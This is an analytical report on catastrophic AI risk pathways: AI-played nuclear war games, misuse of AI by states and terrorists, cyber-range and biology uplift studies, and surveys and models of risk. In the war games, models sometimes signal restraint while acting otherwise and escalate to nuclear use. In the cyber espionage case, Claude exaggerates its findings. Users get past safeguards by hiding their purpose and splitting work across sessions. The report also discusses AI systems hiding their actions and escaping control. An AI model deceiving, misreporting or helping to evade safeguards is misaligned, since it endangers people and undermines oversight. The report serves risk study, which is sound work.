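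Recent experiments have studied escalation by having AI systems play the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament at King's College London between the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two fictional nuclear superpowers through crises over matters such as alliances, resources and the survival of a regime. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could announce restraint and then attack. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

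Payne found that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95 per cent of the games. That figure does not measure how often the models used nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of games in which each model crossed each of four thresholds.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
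| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Every model used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in most of its games. The share of games in which at least one side used them can exceed any single model's share, because either player could use them. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. According to Payne's main text, only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the game's accident rule raised the action to the maximum, though some of the paper's footnotes describe these cases as choices. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

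Time pressure seemed to matter most for GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. The deadlines also meant that a losing side would soon lose permanently, whereas a leader who receives a false warning has little time but does not yet know whether they face a loss.

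The accident rule is the closest the games come to a fabricated provocation. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told this was unintended. Its opponent had to infer the motive. The action still took place within the game, so the opponent never had to judge whether a strike or troop movement was real, and no third party supplied evidence about it. The games therefore provide evidence about how models respond to hostile acts, but not about whether they can recognise a fabricated one.

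A catalytic plot depends on a leader wrongly believing that an attack is coming. In two games with deadlines, Gemini made the opposite error. It identified signs that GPT-5.2 might be about to strike but predicted restraint, because GPT-5.2 had held back before. A player used to empty threats may be harder to provoke, though also easier to surprise with a real attack.

The models also can't stand in for human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also highly sensitive to the scenario's wording. That sensitivity would matter if a government asked an AI system to interpret a forged report, but the King's College games didn't include that role.

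In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that the King's College results offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of repetitions of his own simulations, using military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from exercises with human participants. One scenario was a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional fighting in a region, rather than when the state itself faced collapse, and that use usually stayed limited.

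If Keay's pattern holds for real governments, a forgery alone would rarely lead straight to a nuclear launch. The provoker would first have to start a conventional war, and then one side would have to come close to losing it. That would give the two governments days or weeks to discover the deception. The plot would still be dangerous, because a conventional war between nuclear powers could continue after both sides learned how it began. Keay's results come from language models, although he reached similar conclusions from exercises with people.

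### An experiment that could settle more of the question

Neither the King's College games nor Keay's simulations placed forged evidence in front of a working government team. An exercise could do this without revealing methods to attackers. Experienced analysts and former officials could work through a crisis using realistic sources, secure communications and the AI tools their agencies use. The organisers would give a forged item to some teams, chosen at random, and run the same crisis without it for the others.

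Researchers running a war game could measure each link between an attempted provocation and a war separately: whether the forgery reached the people playing the leaders, whether they believed it and for how long, and whether it changed the military action they recommended. Repeating the game with and without AI tools would show whether the tools expose forgeries or help them go undetected. Other versions could give players less time to decide or cut off their contact with the rival government, which would test the sceptics' two main safeguards.

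Some teams should also receive genuine evidence of an attack, because a team that dismissed every alarming report would never fall for a forgery but would miss a real threat. The most useful result would be a comparison of how often teams accepted false warnings and how often they rejected true ones.

A small exercise could not rule out a rare disaster. If none of 20 teams given a forgery recommended a strike, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. With 300 teams, that limit would fall to about 1 per cent, but few organisers could recruit so many qualified people. The earlier links are easier to study because belief and delay should be common enough for even a few dozen teams to reveal large differences.

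Participants would also know that no cities were at risk, so the organisers could not reproduce the fear of a real crisis. Records from actual crises would help fill this gap. India and Pakistan, for example, could eventually release their intelligence assessments from May 2025, which would show whether any of the fakes entered official reports and who caught them. Until then, the public evidence shows what ministers and broadcasters repeated, but not what commanders believed when they chose their targets.

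## Do hostile actors have the will and the means?

Deliberately causing a catastrophe takes both motive and ability, and few actors have both. AI gives people skills more readily than motives, so the danger it adds depends on how many people already have the motive and lack only the skill.

### Groups that sought mass death or collapse

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that sought mass death. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a coming world war would kill most people outside the cult. His followers included trained scientists, and they had ample money and several years to work. They tried biological weapons first and are not known to have killed anyone with them. They had more success with nerve agents, though even the Tokyo subway attack was meant to disrupt expected police raids rather than to end the world. Aum's scientists could read the published research but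 struggled with the practical work, so an AI assistant would have had to help them with that.

Other extremists want a civil war more than a high death toll. Researchers use the term "accelerationism" for the belief that violence can hasten a society's collapse and clear the way for a new one. In 2025 an American court sentenced Brandon Russell, who founded the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, to 20 years in prison for plotting to attack the electricity grid around Baltimore. The plot failed and did not depend on AI.

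The clearest success for a strategy of engineering conflict inside a state came in Iraq. In 2004 American officials released a letter that they attributed to the jihadist leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. It proposed attacking Shia Muslims so that they would retaliate against Sunnis and start a sectarian war. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of the al-Askari shrine in Samarra, one of the holiest Shia sites. Officials blamed Zarqawi's organisation. Thousands of people died in the sectarian killing that followed. The plan alone does not explain the war, because Iraq already had an occupation, rival militias and two years of bombings.

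Aum is almost the only known group to have combined a wish for mass death with a serious weapons programme. If one such group appeared in 50 years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one every 2,000 years to one every nine years. The count also depends on how such groups are defined. Al-Qaeda sought biological and nuclear weapons and killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, but it wanted a political order in which its followers would live. Including it would double the count. Groups that gave up because they lacked the means may have left no record, and AI would help those groups most. Any estimate of p in the argument from numbers is therefore mostly a guess.

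### What states have been willing to do

States seldom want collapse, but they have often deceived one another about who did what. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had a secret network plant bombs at American and British sites in Egypt, hoping that local extremists would be blamed and that Britain would decide to keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egyptian police caught the agents. In February 2018, according to a later American indictment, Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malicious software made to look like North Korean work. Analysts recognized the imitation within weeks.

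In the Olympic case, Moscow planted false evidence against a nuclear-armed state. Nothing suggests that it wanted a war in Korea, but it was willing to risk one for a much smaller aim. An operation like this could also start a war by accident if the victim were already expecting an attack.

More recent deception uses AI but has mostly been limited to propaganda. Arab News cites media investigations that found Israel had paid for campaigns that used fake think tanks and AI-generated papers with no real authors to influence chatbots' answers about Gaza. A government that can plant such papers could also plant false reports about a rival, though persuading the public is very different from provoking a war.

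Proxy forces give states another way to deny involvement. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI might shorten the decades of training, funding and contact a state needs to build a network of proxies. They are less confident in this idea than in their other claims about terrorism, because AI has not yet enabled any cooperation between groups that was impossible before.

### What developers have caught

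Much of the public evidence that hostile actors use AI comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using its Claude models to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

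The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing defences. Groups of AI agents then looked for weaknesses, got in where they could and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The operators used mostly ordinary open-source tools, so what was new was having AI coordinate them.

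Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude's reports often exaggerated its findings. They included login details that did not work and public information presented as discoveries, so the operators had to check the results. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures labour saved, and a state intelligence service could have hired people to do that work. The group was also gathering intelligence, which governments commonly do and which is weak evidence of any wish to cause a catastrophe.

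Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case closer to mass violence. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance and control software. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all, partly because the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions.

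The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, since its members returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, which they could keep using after the ban.

Anthropic observes that the actors in its weapons development cases already had expertise and access to hardware. This fits the experience of Aum, for which lack of knowledge was only one obstacle. It also suggests that AI currently helps people who have already made progress towards a weapon more than it helps complete beginners. However, Anthropic sees only its own chat logs, so it cannot tell how far a programme would have got without its model's help.

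Both reports come from Anthropic, which benefits from showing that it catches abuse, and warnings about powerful models also advertise their power. The company withholds most of the details that an outsider would need to check its claims. Another case in the September report, a Russian espionage operation, has some outside support because Microsoft had published its own account of one of the methods in July. Press stories about the Yemen cell mostly repeat Anthropic's account.

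Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and it can choose only from what it detects, so the cases are not a random sample either. In a separate analysis, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of people behind those accounts may differ, and the data cover only one company. Skilled users who hid their purpose well would be missing from the data.

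The biology cases in the September report show that intent is hard to judge even when the conversations are available. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with Claude, using older and weaker models because the safeguards on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. It does not claim that this researcher, or anyone else in the biology cases, intended harm, because the same work can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and the researcher may not know which. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed that their research was basic or defensive, so a survey of their motives would have found almost no cause for concern.

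### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Tests of AI models measure only what a model can do, which avoids the problem of intent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and checks whether a model can take them over without human help. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

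Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covers a second round of results in May, and its *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a third in December, on a better-defended network called Zero Energy.

| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
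| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The December result is harder to dismiss, because nobody had planted a route into Zero Energy and AISI had not seen such inventive problem-solving on its earlier networks. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

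The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a standard Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

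Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the December result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Military warning systems are a different kind of target, and AISI's results do not show that a model could get into one.

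### The biology trial

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory found no such leap. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters.

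On the study's main measure, four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the procedures. But the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed analysis of genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

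The result of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Because completion was so low, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that people with models succeeded at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as people without them. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

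The British government had given a more alarming picture two months earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Both statements could be true, since a model may help a beginner complete one procedure but not a whole sequence of them. The whole sequence matters more for making a weapon. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

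### Why the two results differ

AISI's models acted directly in an all-software environment, where a failed attempt set them back little and they could immediately try something else. In the laboratory, a novice had to carry out the advice and often couldn't tell good advice from bad, and mistakes with living cells can take days to show. The dates also matter, because most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, while the models that took over Zero Energy were more than a year newer.

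The studies also measured different things. Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not, to measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to what an actor can do. AISI had no comparison group and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. If a state's hackers could already break into Zero Energy, AI would save them time and money without giving them a new ability. The same model might make the attack possible for a small group with no hackers.

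Neither study shows how much 2026 models would help a group like Aum, with trained scientists, funds and patience. Such people might gain more than novices did, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because they already know most of the information the model would give them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case. Anthropic says it can no longer give the assurance it gave for its 2025 models, that they fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This is an admission of uncertainty, not a finding that the newer models do help. A trial with experienced scientists and current models would be far more informative, though its organisers would have to take great care over which tasks they set and what they published.

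### How quickly the means spread

A company can ban users from its own service, but it can't do the same with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, modify and run the trained parameters its developer has published. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises AISI's estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. The gap was about seven months on simulated networks, but AISI ran fewer of those tests and is less confident in the figure.

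AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps as quickly. The NCSC's Haigh estimates the lag at four to six months and expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. If he is right, the safeguards on today's best closed models give defenders only months to prepare.

The lag between closed and open-weight models varies by skill. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a simulation in which models write software to steer a drone into a vehicle. The best closed model hit its target on 20 per cent of launches across all conditions, compared with 1.6 per cent for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. No model could consistently handle the hardest conditions. Anthropic adds that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain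 an important constraint for now.

Some of the people in Anthropic's September report were already using other models alongside Claude. One developer ran a platform for virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and set it up so that more permissive models handled requests Claude would refuse. A China-based actor building targeting software also ran a model on an internal network. Strict safeguards on one product make these users' work slower or worse without stopping it.

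Dangerous skills also spread without AI. Kempkey and colleagues, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, report that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In their judgement, what has spread so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge". According to later reports, people linked to the cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the rise in attacks began before that training.

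People who learn in a war zone gain practical experience that Aum's scientists and the novices in the biology trial lacked. Kempkey and colleagues expect such experience to make attempts at catastrophic terrorism more likely to succeed, but not more frequent. They think AI help with planning could raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, though the physical difficulty of an attack would still limit the harm. They do not estimate the size of these effects. The cartels fit the judgement about experience, since they had been fighting the state and one another for years before they took up drones.

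## How the pathways compare in likelihood and harm

Ranking the pathways requires estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, and nobody has reliable figures for either. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) offers a way to organise the guesswork by treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a provoked war, the threat is someone with the will and the means to provoke it, the vulnerability is a government that cannot check what it sees in time, and the consequence is the war. The framework fits accidents less well because they have no hostile actor.

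Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. People in the field still share their best guesses at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The number also doesn't specify a cause, so two people who both answer 10 per cent would want governments to do quite different things if one is thinking of misaligned systems and the other of nuclear war.

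### What researchers guessed in 2020

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), whose data are now six years old. In August 2020, the researchers wrote to 135 people at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each person to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The answers therefore don't indicate how likely such a catastrophe is.

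Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned systems: a single system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many systems that accidentally learned to seek influence during training, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The fourth was a war between humans that became an existential catastrophe only because of developments in AI. The fifth was intentional misuse of AI outside such a war. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

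The median answer for each named scenario fell between 10 and 12.5 per cent, with 20 per cent for "other". Three of the named scenarios involved misalignment, while war and misuse had one each. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50 per cent in total. (Medians, unlike means, need not add up.) The mean answers imply that war and misuse together received roughly 30 per cent. So this group considered misalignment the leading danger in 2020, but still thought there was a substantial chance that people would cause the catastrophe deliberately or in a war.

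The respondents disagreed widely, which the averages do not show. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant "completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly".

The survey is also little help with engineered conflict, because its war category would have included both a nuclear war that a forger used AI to provoke and wars that grew out of an arms race without a plotter. The researchers warned in the comments below the results that the scenarios overlap and that readers should treat the findings only as "signposts".

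The choice of respondents also affects the results, since people who take a job in AI safety are likely to worry about misalignment already. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, cites an earlier poll in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent. It also notes that the earlier polls may have missed people who thought the subject was silly and didn't reply.

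Larger polls have followed, but the best-known ones do not divide the risk of extinction by cause. The research group AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers on how likely human extinction is. One respondent, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part, and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not specify a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the answers do not help anyone decide whether to fund hotlines or alignment research.

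In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that estimated the risks from some causes separately. Its superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, gave nuclear weapons about a 4 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and AI about 2 per cent. For extinction, they gave AI about 0.4 per cent and nuclear weapons 0.07 per cent. Specialists gave higher figures throughout and ranked AI first on both questions. Because the superforecasters' ranking depended on how much harm was involved, a claim that one pathway is "the main danger" is unclear unless it specifies the level of harm. The tournament did not produce a separate estimate for a nuclear war that someone used AI to provoke.

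### From small wars to great-power war

Kempkey and colleagues break a pathway into steps and ask how AI might change each one, rather than asking experts for one overall number. They study whether smaller conflicts raise the likelihood of war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI systems.

They use two models for great-power war. The direct model follows a particular small war as it draws in larger states:

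great-power wars = rate of smaller wars × share in which great powers take opposing sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share in which de-escalation works)

Kempkey and colleagues call the result the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one. Since the formula includes the rate of smaller wars, the result makes more sense as an expected number of great-power wars per year. They do not model deliberate provocation, but a forgery that started a civil war or drew in a patron would raise the formula's earlier terms, and one that spoiled peace talks would raise its last term.

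The Cold War is an obvious problem for this model, because it produced dozens of proxy wars and none led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the pressure was high and the two governments were good at containing it. American early-warning systems gave 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In 41.4 per cent of 58 cases where a great power had committed to defending an ally, the adversary escalated anyway.

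If they are right, the last term deserves the most attention. Suppose de-escalation fails 1 time in 100. A rise to 2 in 100 would be almost invisible in the historical record, but it would double the expected number of great-power wars. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to weaken de-escalation, though better early warning and communication could offset or even reverse this.

The indirect model multiplies the existing rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war and by an "instability effect" from smaller wars, rather than following a single war as it spreads. An effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference, and 1.2 means that they raise the risk by a fifth. Smaller wars can raise this value by unsettling alliances. Three military governments in the Sahel, for instance, expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Wars also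 serve as testing grounds for weapons, as Ukraine has for AI-assisted targeting and drones, and rivals who see a weapon succeed may hurry to match it.

A world with many small wars could therefore be dangerous even if none of them was likely to draw in a great power. But the evidence that weapons testing in these wars adds to the danger is mixed. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely. Cheap drones in Ukraine have made massed armoured attacks extremely expensive, which favours defenders, and arms races do not reliably end in war.

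### Direction without size

Kempkey and colleagues use "likely" and "highly likely" throughout their paper to express confidence about the direction of a change, not its size. When they call an increase in terrorists' success rate "highly likely", they mean that the rate will probably go up. It could rise from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent or to 10 per cent.

The terrorism model is a simple product:

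expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They judge how three developments would affect each term as AI advances.

| Development | More attempts | More successes | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
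| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

These phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent and "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent. A rise in severity could add more to expected harm than a rise in the success rate, even though it is less likely. Suppose, with invented sizes, that there is an 85 per cent chance of the success rate rising by a tenth and a 45 per cent chance of severity rising tenfold. On average, the change in success rate would add about 9 per cent to expected harm, while the change in severity would multiply it by about five. The table does not show which change would actually add more.

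The background evidence has a similar gap. About nine in ten terrorist attacks take place in countries already in conflict, and attacks there are five to six times deadlier than in peaceful countries. This is good evidence that war and terrorism occur together, but almost all of these attacks are conventional. Kempkey and colleagues also cite a United Nations survey of 27 experts on malicious use of AI for terrorism, a category broad enough to include writing propaganda with a chatbot. Of those experts, 44 per cent thought such use "very likely" and the rest thought it "somewhat likely".

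Kempkey and colleagues do not model loss of control with a formula, because they think even rough parameters would give false precision. They describe three ways a smaller war could contribute to it. Pressure could lead to hasty deployment of AI systems. A government whose civil service is falling apart might give AI systems more information and authority to fill the gap. The confusion of war might also make it harder to notice that a system was misbehaving or to stop it. All three require that the people fighting small wars obtain highly capable AI.

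Kempkey and colleagues open by asking whether smaller conflicts come within a factor of ten of great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk, but they never estimate the risk from great-power conflict. They acknowledge this and claim only that researchers should not assume the gap is large. They argue well for this more modest claim.

### Causal chains without probabilities

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the pathways for six risks, each from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. The paper does not assign probabilities or severity, so it cannot rank the risks, but it can show where somebody might interrupt a pathway. For a biological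 weapon, that could be before a dangerous design tool is released or much later, when health services are trying to contain an outbreak.

Chin also classifies the risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or many cause it, and whether it follows directly from AI or is a side effect of something else. Chin classifies geopolitical conflict as unintentional and indirect, since competition over AI raises tension and almost any event might then trigger a war. A provoked war fits the second step of that chain, except that somebody intends it. The cyber chain is a closer match because its possible consequences include "increased international conflicts". A false-flag intrusion would start in the cyber chain and end in the geopolitical one.

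The paper's historical examples fall far short of the catastrophes it describes. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill several million people or severely disrupt the social and political order. The precedent for biological attack is the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The precedent for sudden loss of control is the 1973 military coup in Chile, and the causal chain comes from a work of fiction. These examples help explain the mechanisms, but nobody could confidently extrapolate from five deaths to millions.

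### Could any of them kill everyone?

The most systematic work on severity is a study that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed it, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Only extinction counted, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society.

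They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

| Scenario | What stands in the way of extinction | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too dispersed, and the warheads too few to irradiate all farmland | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive unless something reached them too | Possible, likelihood undetermined |
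| Potent greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to make huge quantities without being caught | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

Extinction would be very hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. He expects that some people would survive even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads.

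The team concluded that to cause extinction, an AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's statement that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

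RAND's finding counts against accidents as a cause of extinction and seems to strongly support the view that intent is the main danger. But it does not favour human misuse over misalignment, because the intent could belong to an AI system rather than a person. People who fear misalignment would also dispute that extinction requires an intent to cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else, much as builders destroy an anthill. RAND did not test this possibility in any of its three scenarios, though Vermeer concedes that someone might unintentionally create a system with all four capabilities.

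*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the same month, is much more pessimistic. It concludes that the default course of AI development has "an unacceptably high likelihood of leading to human extinction". The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because RAND estimated how hard the task would be and did not forecast how capable AI would become. Someone who expects a superintelligent system with its own robots and factories would think it could acquire all four capabilities.

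RAND's result sets an upper limit on the harm from engineered conflict. A third party who tricked two nuclear states into fighting might kill more people than any war in history, but would very probably not cause human extinction. The limit may be a little higher than the nuclear scenario suggests because, as RAND points out, a much smaller population in a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Extinction could therefore follow later even if many people survived the war.

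In a separate study of six ways that AI might cause a major war, RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that none was likely to trigger one directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and humans oversee AI systems. Kempkey and colleagues gave the same answer about the Cold War. The weakness of both answers is that they depend on those restraints continuing to work.

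### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a government wants to know whether outside provocation or its own errors are more likely to start a war. The numbers below are all invented and are meant only to show how changing them affects the result.

| Step | Provocation | Provocation, all in crises | Internal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts or false reports per year | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Share reaching leaders | 0.3 | 0.3 | included below |
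| Share of those that leaders believe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 (reached and believed) |
| Share of those acted on | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Share of those that escalate to war | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected wars per year | 0.00075 | 0.003 | 0.0025 |

Internal errors produce fewer false reports than provocateurs do, but leaders believe more of them because they arrive through trusted channels. Leaders are more likely to act on a provocation they believe, because the forger designs it to prompt action. In ordinary times, errors would cause a war more than three times as often as provocations, once in 400 years compared with once in about 1,300. If the provoker saves every attempt for a crisis and leaders then act on a fifth of the forgeries they believe, provocation becomes slightly more likely than error to cause a war.

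Forgeries would cause more wars than errors if leaders acted on more than about 17 per cent of the forgeries they believe, and nobody knows whether the real figure is 2 per cent or 40. The same would be true if there were 34 forgery attempts a year instead of ten. But errors can also happen in a crisis. If all five false reports arrived in crises, and this made leaders four times as likely to act on them, errors would cause 0.01 wars a year, again more than forgeries.

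Moderately good estimates would not settle the comparison either. Suppose an analyst's guess for each of the five factors in a provocation is typically wrong by a factor of three, in either direction, and the errors are independent. Some of the errors cancel out, but the final estimate will still typically be wrong by a factor of about 12, while 0.00075 and 0.0025 differ by a factor of little more than three.

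The government can act without knowing which risk is greater. If better verification halved the share of false reports that leaders believed, whatever their source, both risks would fall by half. But verification would do nothing about a terrorist group with a pathogen or a general with a loyal robot army, so choosing between those dangers and a mistaken war would be as hard as before. These outcomes differ in harm as well as likelihood, and comparing them would require some way to weigh millions of deaths against a tyranny that might last for centuries.

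### When one pathway sets off another

All these comparisons treat the pathways as separate, but a real event may combine several. Chin gives the example of an AI race that leads an authoritarian government to carry out an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. That would involve competition, then deliberate misuse, and then possibly a malfunction.

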